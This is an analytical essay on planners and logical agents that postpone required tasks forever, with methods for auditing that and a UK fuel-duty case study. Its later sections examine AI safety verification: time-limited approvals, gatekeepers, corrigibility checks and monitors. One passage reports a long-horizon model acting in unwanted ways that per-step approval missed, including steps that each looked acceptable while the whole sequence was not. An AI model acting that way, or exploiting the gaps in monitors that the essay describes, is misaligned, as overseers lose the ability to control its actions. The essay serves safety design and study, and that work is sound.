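Weaver addresses a narrower question than who presses the button, namely when a machine may act on a proof that it hasn't checked itself. He adds the term "assertible" to the machine's theory, meaning roughly that a perfect justification exists. The theory lets us conclude that a true sentence is assertible, but it has no rule for concluding that an assertible sentence is true. Without that rule, the theory can prove that all its own theorems are assertible and still avoid Löb's theorem.

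The designer then lets the machine act whenever it proves that the relevant sentence is assertible. The machine can use an assistant's proof without rereading it. It can also act when it has proved "the sentence is true or provable", or that a statement is provable for each number separately. This is safe if the underlying theory of arithmetic is sound, because Weaver shows that the machine then never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible.

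Relying on a successor's decisions is harder. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* describes Weaver's suggestion that an agent should act on "it is provable that it is provable that A" just as it would on A, however many times "provable" occurs. The agent can then use notes it wrote earlier. But when it sees a copy of itself act, it can conclude only that the copy had a proof with some unknown number of these repetitions, so it still can't act on the copy's decision.

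*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* models such reasoners with two combined logics of knowledge and belief that don't collapse when an agent can refer to its own beliefs. Giving up the rule that whatever an agent knows is true would also avoid the collapse. The agent would then know that "if I know this, it is true" only for the particular things it knows. Ahrenbach, who wrote the paper, leaves that option to others because it conflicts with how philosophers have always understood knowledge.

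Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study agents that use probabilities, for which Löb's theorem doesn't hold. In their definition, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the most realistic version of the result, the agent has to know how its later self decides, but not what that self will do.

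The assumptions are strong, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge. A modification can change the response to only one observation and can't lead to further modifications. The agent also has to know how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is, which they compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. The result covers only whether an agent leaves its successor alone, not whether the successor then does the task.

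### The button under a three-step window

Neither the control papers nor the papers on the paradox compare the two problems, so the comparison from here on is an argument from their results. As an example, a planner with a moving window faces the same button, and a rule requires every plan to include a press within the next three steps. The timing of the press doesn't affect how good a plan is, and the planner breaks ties by picking the plan with the latest press.

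The first plan is to press at step 3, the second to press at step 4, and so on. As with the tank that was always scheduled for cleaning, every plan passes the check but the planner never acts. If the planner picked the earliest of the equally good plans, it would press at once. The outcome depends on how the software breaks ties, which a designer may never have thought about.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) describes a closely related planner, an agent that cares only about the next two steps. It can move right, or move up to collect a reward. It moves right, intending to move up at the next step, but then changes its plan and moves right again, and repeats this forever without collecting anything. An agent that cares about everything up to a fixed date doesn't change its plans in this way. According to the paper, serious cases seem rare among game-playing agents, presumably because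 most strategic games don't offer rewards of this kind. But in a simulation from *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, an agent that looked ten steps ahead kept planning to leave a small reward for a better one and never left.

### Pairing the repairs

**Descending theories and a shrinking window.** If every plan for the button has to end at step 8 instead of three steps ahead, the planner waits seven times and presses at step 8. The agent that starts with $T_7$ does the same if it waits whenever it can. In both cases, a countdown that nobody may reset forces the action. If each successor gets $T_7$ back, each agent relies on its own theory and Löb's theorem applies. Unlike the planner, which has to work out every step to the end, the agent doesn't need to know what its successors will do.

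Trust about safety and recursive feasibility both pass a guarantee from each step to the next without end, but neither guarantees that a task gets done. The three-step planner always has a plan that passes the check, because it is always still possible to press the button. The agent presses the button because it can't find the proof it needs before it may wait, whereas the planner waits because it may do so unless the check forbids it. For a task that has to get done, it is therefore safer to make doing it the default and to require a justification for each delay.

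**Discounting and a penalty for delay.** The three-step planner presses at once if a press is worth 1 at the first step, 0.9 at the second and 0.81 at the third. A penalty of 0.1 for each step of waiting has the same effect. But discounting shrinks later costs as well as later rewards. In the tank example, the planner put off the clean-up because it discounted the cost of cleaning and got no reward for cleaning. A penalty for each step of delay works in both cases if it is larger than what the planner saves by waiting. A chance of permanent failure works like a discount here too, and it helps only if the planner loses something when the task never gets done.

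### Where the likeness fails

The three-step planner makes no mistake in its reasoning. Each of its plans is feasible, and if an operator turned off replanning after any check, the system would press the button two steps later. With replanning on, the planner doesn't carry the plan out, so anyone who reads the plan as a forecast will be wrong. However, the planner's decision to wait doesn't depend on that forecast.

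Holding the system to its earlier plan fixes the planner but not the logical agent, which has no dated plan that an operator could enforce. The agent's error is to conclude falsely that somebody will press the button. A sound theory fixes the agent because it can no longer prove that conclusion. The planner would keep waiting even with a sound theory, because every statement its check relies on is already true.

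The planner and the agent also differ in how far ahead they look. The planner considers three steps and ignores everything after them, including its own later decisions. The agent has no horizon and reasons about its later decisions. The agent's problem disappears if its world has a last step. Each of the planner's windows already has a last step, but that step moves forward with the window.

A designer might try to fix the planner by having it predict its own replanning. To find out whether waiting now leads to a press, the planner would have to work out what it will choose at the next check, whose window reaches one step further, and then at the check after that. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) makes this point about investors who plan over a moving horizon. Once they take tomorrow's decisions into account, they must also consider tomorrow's horizon, and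 the horizon moves into the distant future. The paper concludes that the moving-horizon problem then essentially disappears.

For the button, however, the planner would now have the same problem as the logical agent. It would face an endless series of later decisions, and at each step it could conclude that it will press the button at one of them. A planner that reasons about its own later decisions therefore also needs a fixed end date, a penalty for delay or something else that prevents it from postponing the task forever.

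## Detecting postponement in a record of plans and actions

Each of the three-step planner's plans for the button looks reasonable by itself, so an auditor has to compare successive plans to catch the postponement. The quickest way is to record, at each check, how much time remains until the plan completes the task.

### The time remaining

Suppose the system makes check $k$ at step $k$, and its plan completes the task at step $c_k$. The time remaining is $r_k=c_k-k$. Here are six checks for each of three patterns:

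| Check | On schedule: planned step | Time remaining | Receding: planned step | Time remaining | Slipping: planned step | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 11 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 12 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

If the number falls by one per step, the task is on schedule, but if it stays constant, the task is being postponed each time the window moves. The first row is the same for all three patterns, so an auditor can't identify the pattern from a single plan.

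If the planned date slips by an average of $s$ steps per check, the time remaining falls by $1-s$ per check, and a task that first looked $r$ steps away takes about $r/(1-s)$ checks. In the slipping pattern $s$ is one half, so a task that looked six steps away takes about twelve checks. With $s=0.9$ it takes about sixty, and with $s=1$ the system never finishes. If the system carries out $m$ steps between checks, the number of steps remaining should fall by $m$ each time.

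Some logs need more care:

- The plans may not contain the task at all. The wheeled robot that stands still has no planned arrival, so the auditor writes "none" in every row. But "none" can also be harmless. The tank planner with a deadline at step 50 had no clean-up in its first 47 plans and still cleaned on time, so the auditor has to read the requirement along with the log.
- A recurring task should reach zero before the number goes up again, and the record of actions should confirm that the system did the task at that point. A monitor that sees only an AI agent's actions has no planned dates to compare.
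- If the system is using up a budget to hold off a harm, the auditor has to record the budget too.

### When a delay is justified

A planned date can slip for a good reason, for example because the pump's new seal hasn't arrived. To distinguish such delays from perpetual postponement, the log should record at every slip what the system has learned since the last check that makes the later date better, and what is lost by waiting longer.

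The auditor can test the planner's stated reason for a delay by running the check again with that reason removed. Suppose the planner says it moved a repair to Thursday because a seal was missing. If it still picks Thursday when the auditor tells it that the seal is in stock, the missing seal isn't the reason.

New information should also sometimes move a date earlier. If a date were equally likely to move either way at each check, and the moves were independent, ten slips in a row would have a probability of 1 in 1,024. Real delays can break both assumptions, since one late delivery can cause slips at several checks and a job due at the next step can hardly move earlier. A long run of slips is therefore a reason to look more closely, but isn't proof by itself.

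The auditor needs a running total of the cost of waiting, because each postponement may cost very little. Suppose the worn seal wastes 2 a day in electricity, a new one costs 100, and the planner's cost function leaves out the electricity. After 50 days the wasted electricity has cost as much as a new seal, and the pump still needs one. The total shows the auditor what repeated postponement costs, though money already lost shouldn't affect today's decision.

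### A tax rise that was always about to happen

The UK has a public log of this kind for fuel duty, a tax on each litre of petrol and diesel. The stated policy of successive governments has been to raise the duty every year in line with inflation. Parliament requires the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, to base its forecasts on stated policy, so every forecast includes the rises.

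The OBR's *Fuel duties* records that governments moved the fuel duty rise planned for April 2011 to January 2012, then to August 2012, then to January 2013, and then cancelled it. They then cancelled the inflation rises planned for every year from 2013 to 2026. By the end of the 2010–15 Parliament, the rate was already about 20 percent lower than the OBR had assumed in June 2010, according to its *The indexation of excise and environmental duties in our forecast*.

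An auditor who listed each year's rise in a separate row would see a series of cancelled tasks, each apparently closed. The auditor would see the postponement only by following "the next rise" from one budget to the next.

In March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up oil prices, the government also cut the duty by 5 pence a litre for one year. The log for the end of that cut looks like this:

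| Decision | First step of the reversal due | Months remaining |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | March 2023 | 12 |
| March 2023 | March 2024 | 12 |
| March 2024 | March 2025 | 12 |
| October 2024 | March 2026 | 17 |
| November 2025 | September 2026 | 9 |
| May 2026 | January 2027 | 7 |
| October 2026 | July 2027 | 8 |

The latest extension, to 30 June 2027, appears in HM Treasury's *Breathing space for Scottish families and businesses at Budget* (2026). Over the 55 months the table covers, the planned date moved back by 51 months.

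New information explains some of these slips better than others. In October 2026 diesel had passed £2 a litre, which the government blamed partly on the conflict in the Middle East, as OilReview's *Велика Британія продовжила зниження паливного акцизу до липня 2027 року* (2026) reports. But when the government extended the cut in November 2025, pump prices had fallen to their lowest level since 2021, according to its *Fuel duty rates*, so the high prices that justified the original cut can't explain that extension.

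A single postponement also costs far less than the whole series. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), in *Response to today's announcement on road and fuel taxation* (2026), estimated that the May 2026 delay would have a one-off cost of about £200 million. Keeping the 5p cut permanently would cost about £2.3 billion a year by 2029–30. Business Motoring's *Autumn Budget 2025* (2025) quotes an OBR total of £120 billion for all the freezes and cuts from 2010–11 to 2026–27.

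The OBR had noticed the pattern, writing in 2024 that governments had "rarely" implemented the planned fuel duty rises (quoted in ConservativeHome's *Fuel duty looks set to become a 4 billion black hole*, 2024). The OBR can list the rises as a risk to its forecast, but it can't leave them out of the forecast. A checker that can comment on repeated postponement but must accept each new plan won't stop the postponement.

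It also isn't clear that anyone intended the planned rises. The OBR's November 2022 forecast included a 23 percent rise for the following March, worth £5.7 billion in the next year (RAC Foundation, *Possible 23% rise in fuel duty under consideration*, 2022). The Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, called the rise an assumption of the OBR's and "not government policy", according to PoliticsHome.

The law makes postponement easy. The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee (2023) noted that the annual rise has no basis in statute and that any change to the rate requires legislation, so the rate stays the same if nobody acts. The 5p cut was set to expire, but governments kept extending it, so making the task the default helps only if the default is hard to change.

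### A target year that stops getting closer

The planned rises make it easier for a government to meet its fiscal rules, because the OBR counts their revenue. The rules from October 2024 require taxes to cover day-to-day spending in a target year, and a broad measure of debt to be falling as a share of national income that year. The target year was at first fixed at 2029–30. Once that became the third year of the forecast, the target year was to be the third year of each new forecast.

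That point has now arrived. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, describes the target for day-to-day spending as one for the third year of the forecast. If the rules stay as they are, the time remaining develops as follows:

| Forecast made in | Target year | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 2029–30 | 5 |
| 2025–26 | 2029–30 | 4 |
| 2026–27 | 2029–30 | 3 |
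| 2027–28 | 2030–31 | 3 |
| 2028–29 | 2031–32 | 3 |

The rule thus changes from the first pattern to the second. A constant three years means that the rule no longer prevents postponement. It doesn't mean that a government is postponing anything, since a government that runs a surplus every year also meets the rule.

The October 2026 budget is hard to classify. According to the OBR, its measures add £8 billion to borrowing in 2026–27, half that the year after and almost nothing in 2028–29. From 2029–30, the target year, they lower borrowing by about £7 billion a year on average. This pattern could come from a planner that scheduled the unpleasant part as late as the check allowed, or from a government that wanted to help people through a temporary rise in energy prices and then pay for it.

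The margin by which the government meets its rule on day-to-day spending has shrunk from £23.6 billion in March to £15 billion. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) defends the fall by arguing that a buffer is meant to be used, and says the government should rebuild it "as soon as conditions allow". That promise has no date, so an auditor would have to enter "none" under time remaining. LBC's *British families face the worst decade for household incomes on record* (2026) reports that Helen Miller, the director of the IFS, said past experience should make people sceptical of tight spending plans in the later years of a forecast.

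The longer record also reflects both real shocks and choices. Ross Martin's *Spring Forecast 2026 at a glance* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the OBR attributed the repeated delays in reducing borrowing to further shocks, weak growth and decisions to loosen policy.

Fuel duty is only a small part of this. In its November 2025 forecast, the OBR warned that freezing the rate would reduce revenue by an average of £3.6 billion a year from 2027–28 to 2030–31. The margin for meeting the rule in that forecast was £21.7 billion, about six times as much. The doubtful rises made the forecast look better, but the government would probably have met the rule without them.

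We can't learn much about machines from this case. Several chancellors from different parties made the decisions, and they had to think about how drivers would vote. It is also a single case that was already well known for its postponements, so we can't use it to estimate how often an automated planner would postpone. The cancelled rises may also have been bad policy, in which case the mistake was keeping them in the forecast.

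An auditor can usually rerun a machine with a different target year to see what it would have done, which is impossible with the Chancellor and the 2013 budget. This makes four further tests possible.

### Four tests on the planner itself

The auditor can **simulate the executed path** by running the whole loop, in which the system plans, checks, takes the first step and plans again, and seeing whether the system does the task. If the planner always chooses the same action in a given state, and the system returns to an earlier state with the task still undone, the auditor can stop, because the system will repeat that cycle forever. One simulated step is enough to expose the postponement in the three-state controller. In the tank with no limit, the sludge keeps rising and no state repeats, so a hundred simulated checks without a clean-up are strong evidence of perpetual postponement but not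 proof.

This test can miss anything that the simulator leaves out. If the simulator uses the planner's own model, it has the same errors, so a car hidden behind a container will be missing from both. The test can also miss a fault that appears only from certain starting states.

**One test is to lengthen the window and see whether the first action changes.** In the tank with a five-step clean-up, a planner with a three-step window waits when the stock is 6, while one with a five-step window starts cleaning. Such a change suggests that the edge of the window was affecting the decision, but the action can also change because predictions further ahead are less accurate.

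If nothing changes, the auditor has learned little. The three-state controller, for example, waits with every odd window of three or more steps. Trying several consecutive lengths, such as 3, 4, 5 and 6, is therefore better than doubling the window once. Even several lengths won't reveal the fault in a planner that always puts the clean-up at the end of its plan.

The auditor can have the system **carry out several steps of one plan without replanning**. If the system then completes the task, the plan was good and replanning caused the postponement. The test has to run at least until the step where the plan completes the task. In the tank example, where every plan ends with a clean-up, the first two steps are waiting and the third is the clean-up, so the test needs at least three steps.

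The test misses faults in the plan itself, such as the robot's plan to stand still. Running the test in a simulator is safer than running it on the real system.

**An auditor can hold the completion date fixed and check whether a plan still passes.** The auditor takes the date from an early plan and requires later plans to meet it. If a plan passes with that date, the system could have kept to it, according to its model. The planner's saving from the delay is the difference in cost between that plan and the one it chose. In the tank example where every plan includes a clean-up, the saving is about 1 on a job that costs 100. If no plan passes, either circumstances have changed or the system has waited too long, and the auditor should be able to tell which from the log.

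A plan may pass only because the model leaves out the real obstacle, such as a seal that hasn't arrived. The test can also make a system look punctual when its first date was already too late. (Keeping the date fixed permanently, instead of only for the test, is one of the cures for postponement.)

On four of the earlier examples, the tests give these results:

| Example | Simulated path | Longer window | One plan carried out | Date held fixed |
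|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank with a clean-up in every plan, N = 3 | never cleans | still waits | cleans at the third step | a plan passes |
| Three-state controller, N = 3 | never leaves | leaves with N = 4, waits with N = 5 | leaves at the second step | a plan passes |
| Wheeled robot very close to its target | stands still | stands still | stands still | no date in the plans |
| Tank with a five-step clean-up, N = 3 | stock goes above 10 | cleans in time with N = 5 | waits | no date in the plans |

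It makes sense to run the simulation first because it finds all four faults. It doesn't identify the cause, but the other tests help with that. If carrying out one plan gets the task done, the designer should look at the replanning. If only a longer window helps, the window is probably shorter than the lead time. If neither helps, as with the robot, the most likely cause is the cost function. If the plans contain no date, the auditor can choose one and ask for a plan that meets it. If the robot can find such a plan, it is able to reach its target, and it stands still because the cost function penalizes movement too heavily.

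## Short-horizon safety checks on AI systems

Some AI safety proposals would let an AI system act only after a verifier approved its plans, with each approval lasting for a limited period. Such a system runs the same loop as the tank planner, so it can postpone a harm or a necessary job in the same ways.

### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal known as guaranteed-safe AI comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. At present, developers mostly test an AI system for bad behaviour and fix what they find, but they can't test everything. The proposal would have them give a quantitative guarantee, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear power plants must. It has three parts:

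- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each of n steps. A policy that provably meets the specification in the model then meets it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

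They use the word "safety" for the most important requirements of any kind, which is broader than Alpern and Schneider's definition, so a specification can include tasks that must be completed. In one of their examples, a household robot has to clean rooms as well as avoid hurting people. A check over a limited time horizon can enforce the cleaning only if the specification gives a deadline.

### When an approval expires

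Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a finite period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again. They expect this to make guarantees more reliable and verification easier. They point out that shutting down isn't always safe, for example when the system is driving a car, so the system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state.

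The passage on finite periods doesn't specify how long a period should be, or whether each approval must include a proof that the backup will still work when the approval expires. A backup that could rescue the system when the approval is granted may no longer be able to by then.

However, the paper's definition of a guaranteed-safe system is stricter, requiring the world model to cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification. Taken literally, this means the verifier must check the consequences of a one-week plan for as long as they last. The short period limits what the AI system does before the next approval, but a system whose verifier looks only that far ahead doesn't meet the definition.

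The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, describes a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system run only with a proof that an unsafe outcome is sufficiently unlikely. A typical certificate would state that if condition A holds at time t₀, the probability of condition B at time t₁ lies within a certain range. This form doesn't fix either time, and the designer can choose any condition for B. If A and B are both "the system is in a state from which the backup works", meeting B at the end of one period satisfies the requirement for starting the next, which would not follow if B were only "nobody has been hurt so far".

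The May 2026 version of the thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, puts less emphasis on gatekeepers because international agreement to use them has become less likely. It puts more emphasis on tools that help people and AI systems write and check proofs. The sections on theory, infrastructure and human-AI interaction don't specify how long a guarantee lasts or what condition would end it. They do include monitoring the running system for observations that don't fit the world model.

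Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI have since replied to critics who doubt that long guarantees are possible. They accept that nobody knows how far ahead a verifier could check, but argue that even short guarantees would be useful. One of their examples is the black-box simplex architecture, which resembles model predictive shielding. A capable but untrusted controller runs the system, and a simpler, trusted one takes over while it can still restore safety. The verifier has to check only a couple of steps ahead. This would settle the question about the backup that the 2024 paper leaves open.

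Supporters have also suggested a shutdown timer. The AI system's reward doesn't depend on anything that happens after the timer expires, so the system has no reason to prevent the shutdown. But it also has no reason to leave things in good repair, so the specification has to require that.

### Four questions about a limited approval

The conditions from control theory and the procrastination paradox give a designer four questions to ask about any scheme of this kind:

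1. Can the operators safely leave the system in the state where the approved plan ends? A fallback must work from that state without further approval. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of a failed train, which can come to a halt. An AI system that has signed contracts or released software can't undo this by switching off, so its fallback has to deal with those effects too.

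2. Is the approval long enough for the averting action? If an approval covers N steps and the operators renew it every m steps, an action with lead time L needs N ≥ L + m − 1. If they renew it only when it expires, m equals N, and the condition holds only for actions that take a single step. For anything slower, the check has to look beyond the next renewal or require a safe end state.

3. Do required actions have fixed dates? Renewing an approval must not move the date.

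4. Does the approval rely on a later approval? A verifier might accept a plan that leaves a fault unrepaired because next week's check will surely insist on the repair. Next week's check can rely on the one after it, as the agents with the button did. A designer can test for this by asking whether the plan would still be acceptable if no further approval ever came.

### A plant with weekly approvals

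Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant whose main cooling pump fails on the 61st day after an overhaul. An overhaul takes ten days. The pump keeps running for the nine days it takes the parts to arrive, and the plant shuts down on the tenth day while a crew fits them.

Every Monday, a verifier approves a plan for the next seven days if the pump won't fail during that time. The AI system's cost function also covers only seven days. Ordering parts costs money and brings no benefit within the week, so the system doesn't order them as long as a plan without the order passes.

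| Days since overhaul | After seven more days | Weekly check | How long the pump must last if an overhaul starts now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 49 | passes | until day 51: in time |
| 49 | 56 | passes | until day 58: in time |
| 56 | 63 | fails | until day 65: too late |

The last useful day to start an overhaul is day 51, which falls between two checks. On day 56, no plan that keeps the plant running passes the check, so the operators have to shut it down. The pump must keep cooling during the shutdown. If the shutdown takes three days, it ends safely on day 59, but the parts still take nine days to arrive, so the plant loses ten days of production instead of one. If it takes six days, the pump would have to last until day 62, and it fails before then.

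The designer could change the scheme in several ways:

- Renew the seven-day approval every day. Ordinary running then first fails the check on day 54, and a six-day shutdown that starts at once ends on day 60, just in time. It is too late for an overhaul, so the plant still loses production.
- Keep the weekly approvals, but check 16 days ahead, which is 10 + 7 − 1. On day 49 the check reaches day 65, so the plan has to include an overhaul that starts by day 51.
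- Keep the seven-day check, but require each plan to end where the pump can last through a six-day shutdown, or where an overhaul or shutdown already under way will finish in time. On day 49, another week of ordinary running would end on day 56 and leave only four days for a shutdown, so the verifier rejects it. The AI system has to start an overhaul by day 51 or a shutdown by day 54.

As with the tank, the third scheme works only if the designer knows the lead time, which here includes the length of a shutdown.

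The plant also has a relief valve that a crew should test regularly. A faulty valve does no harm until the pressure rises, so a week without a test looks safe in the model. Suppose every seven-day plan must include a test, and the AI system always schedules it for the last day. If the operators renew approvals weekly, the system carries out the whole plan and the crew tests the valve every seventh day. Daily renewal made the pump safer, but it postpones the valve test perpetually, because each day's new plan schedules the test six days away.

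A rule that the last test must never be more than 90 days old works with either schedule, as long as only tests in the plant's records reset the count. As with the tank's deadline, each plan must also leave enough time for the job.

Whether neglected maintenance counts as harm also depends on the specification. In an example from Dalrymple, a person counts as harmed by the AI system only if they would have been unharmed had the system done nothing. Ammann also describes limits relative to doing nothing. If "nothing" means leaving the plant's controls as they are, the pump fails either way, so the neglected maintenance doesn't count as harm. It does count if "nothing" means keeping the plant switched off. A specification for a system with duties must define what happens to those duties when the system does nothing.

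### Does a shorter period make the system safer?

One argument for short periods is that the world model is more accurate over a week than over a year. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong each day, the guarantee holds for a week with a probability of at least 99.3 percent, by the formula from Dalrymple and colleagues. For a year, this lower bound falls to about 69 percent.

However, a plant that runs for a year on weekly approvals runs for the same number of days, so its guarantee for the year is also about 69 percent if nothing else changes. Renewing the approval each week improves the guarantee only if the model is checked against what happened and corrected. If weekly measurements reduced the daily probability of error to 1 in 10,000, the guarantee for the year would rise to about 96 percent.

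Proving that an AI system is safe over a shorter period also takes less computation. A system with ten options each day has ten million possible sequences of choices over one week and a hundred trillion over two. A good verifier doesn't check each sequence individually, but the number of sequences is a large part of why longer periods are harder to verify.

The third advantage is that a person can inspect the results and intervene between periods. After fifty routine approvals, though, the reviewer may no longer read the plans closely, and each plan may look fine even to someone who does. A record of how the planned dates have moved would be more useful than another acceptable plan.

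The plant also has to be able to refuse an approval without losing too much production. If a refusal means losing ten days of production, the operators will be under pressure to accept a doubtful plan. Keeping a set of pump parts in stock would reduce this pressure, because an overhaul would then take one day instead of ten. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) describes a similar principle for industrial processes, in which operators use a learned controller only when it has a certificate and otherwise fall back on a conventional one. Mistakenly refusing the learned controller sacrifices some performance, while mistakenly approving it can lead to a safety violation.

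Some systems can't be safely switched off. A power grid, for instance, has to keep running, so the backup has to be another controller. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the backup its own smaller specification and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings. If no such backup exists, a time-limited approval gives little protection, because the operators can't safely let it expire.

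A more basic objection is that nobody can build an adequate world model for an AI system that deals with people, markets or software. Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed-safe AI "speculative". They argue that engineers can't yet understand AI components well enough to rule out faults in advance. They would instead surround these components with simpler guards that monitor the system while it runs and bring it to a safe state if something goes wrong.

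Dalrymple and colleagues answer doubts about world models by noting that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety assumes something about the world. They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, which would show that good models are possible. But an AI system may have a good model that its verifier lacks, and a plant can fail without any complicated plan. A shorter period helps with a model that slowly drifts away from reality, but not with one that leaves out the relief valve.

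Guards don't avoid the problem entirely. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard may itself need AI to perceive its surroundings, for example to recognise other vehicles. Both approaches also depend on a working fallback, so the four questions apply to both.

A designer can't use the experiments with cars and robot arms described earlier to decide how far ahead a verifier for an AI system should check. This is because those machines move according to known equations, while an AI system that writes software or negotiates with suppliers has no comparable model.

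### What a verifier can decide

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a design that strictly ranks five separate goals, with deferring to people first and the system's ordinary task last. Since an attacker could overwrite these goals, Nayebi also asks whether a verifier could check an arbitrary AI system after such an attack.

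For an unlimited period, the answer is no. No program can decide, for every AI system and every environment, whether the system will ever do something that violates corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops:

1. Take any program P.
2. Build an AI system that does nothing harmful while P runs, and misbehaves once if P stops.
3. A verifier that could always tell whether this system will ever misbehave could also tell whether P ever stops.
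4. No program can do that for every P, so no such verifier exists.

Nayebi shows that the problem remains undecidable even if the verifier has access to the results of current methods for overseeing AI, such as having AI systems debate each other.

The result changes if the verifier considers only the next H steps. According to Nayebi, an efficient randomized algorithm can then decide whether the system is safe for that period, as long as H isn't too large relative to the description of the system and its environment. The verifier can do this without learning anything else about the system, which would protect a company's trade secrets and its users' data.

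A system is "safe" here if the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. A designer can't confirm this by sampling alone, however many runs go well. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, about 4,600 runs would give a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If it were one in a million, that would take about 4.6 million runs. An approval based on sampling should therefore state the failure rate it rules out.

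The undecidability result shows that no single verifier works for all AI systems. A designer can still prove that a particular system is safe forever, as with the tank planner under the right terminal condition, so a guarantee doesn't have to be limited to a short horizon. Nayebi mentions restricting AI systems to a class that a verifier can handle, but thinks people are unlikely to accept this in practice.

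A repeated short check can also protect people from a misbehaviour that no verifier could have predicted at the start. Suppose that P stops at step 1,000,000, the AI system misbehaves at that step, and a verifier checks the next 100 steps at each step. The check first fails at step 999,900, 100 steps before the misbehaviour. The operators can prevent it if switching the system off takes fewer than 100 steps and the system obeys the command.

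Nayebi proves an upper bound on the probability of a violation over T rounds for the five-goal design. The bound is proportional to the combined error in the learned goals and the planning, multiplied by a factor that grows with T. With a discount factor of 0.99, that factor is about 171 for 100 rounds and about 2.3 million for 1,000 rounds. Keeping the same bound for 1,000 rounds as for 100 would therefore require an error about 13,000 times smaller. The true risk may grow more slowly than the bound, but a bound that is useful for a short conversation could be worthless for a system that works for days.

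### Approving one step at a time

The shortest horizon is a single action. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a program that stands between an AI model and the outside world and passes on only what a fixed policy allows. A proof shows that it does this whatever the model outputs, provided the model has no other way to affect the outside world. The guarantee applies to every step the system ever takes, as does a pressure limit on the first step of every plan, so it needs no renewal.

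The protection depends on the policy. A policy that evaluates each action separately can only reject actions, so it can't make the plant's AI system test the relief valve if the system never proposes the test. It can also approve a sequence of actions that are harmful together.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had missed. In one case, each step could look acceptable, but nobody would have approved the outcome of the whole sequence.

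OpenAI paused access to the model and changed its safeguards. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user reviews it. Besides asking whether an action is allowed, the company now asks "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

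To test the new safeguards, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. But it published no detection rates, and the model may not try the same thing again in a replay, so outsiders can't tell how reliable the monitor is.

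This is evidence about the limits of step-by-step approval, but it is not an observed case of perpetual postponement. The trouble came from actions the model took, and the account doesn't describe a task that it kept putting off. The new monitor might also miss such a task, because it checks for signs that the model is bypassing a constraint, and an AI system can reschedule a valve test every morning without bypassing one. To detect this, the monitor would also need a list of required tasks with their dates.

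A designer can also limit the total risk of a sequence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) considers an AI system that only makes predictions, and a guard that releases a prediction only if doing so would raise the risk of a harmful event by no more than a set amount. Many small increases could add up, so the safety argument also needs a limit on the total increase over the deployment. If the designer can show how the individual increases combine, and the deployment has a fixed end, the guard can divide that limit among the releases.

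The paper measures risk in log-odds. Suppose the odds of the event are 1 in 10,000 without any releases, and each release may raise the log-odds by 0.01, which multiplies the odds by about 1.01. If the increases add up, 500 releases can multiply the odds by as much as 148, giving the event a probability of about 1.5 percent. If the total increase is instead limited to 0.5, each of the 500 releases may add 0.001, and the odds rise by at most 65 percent. But if the operators keep extending the deployment and allow another 0.5 each time, the total risk again has no useful limit.
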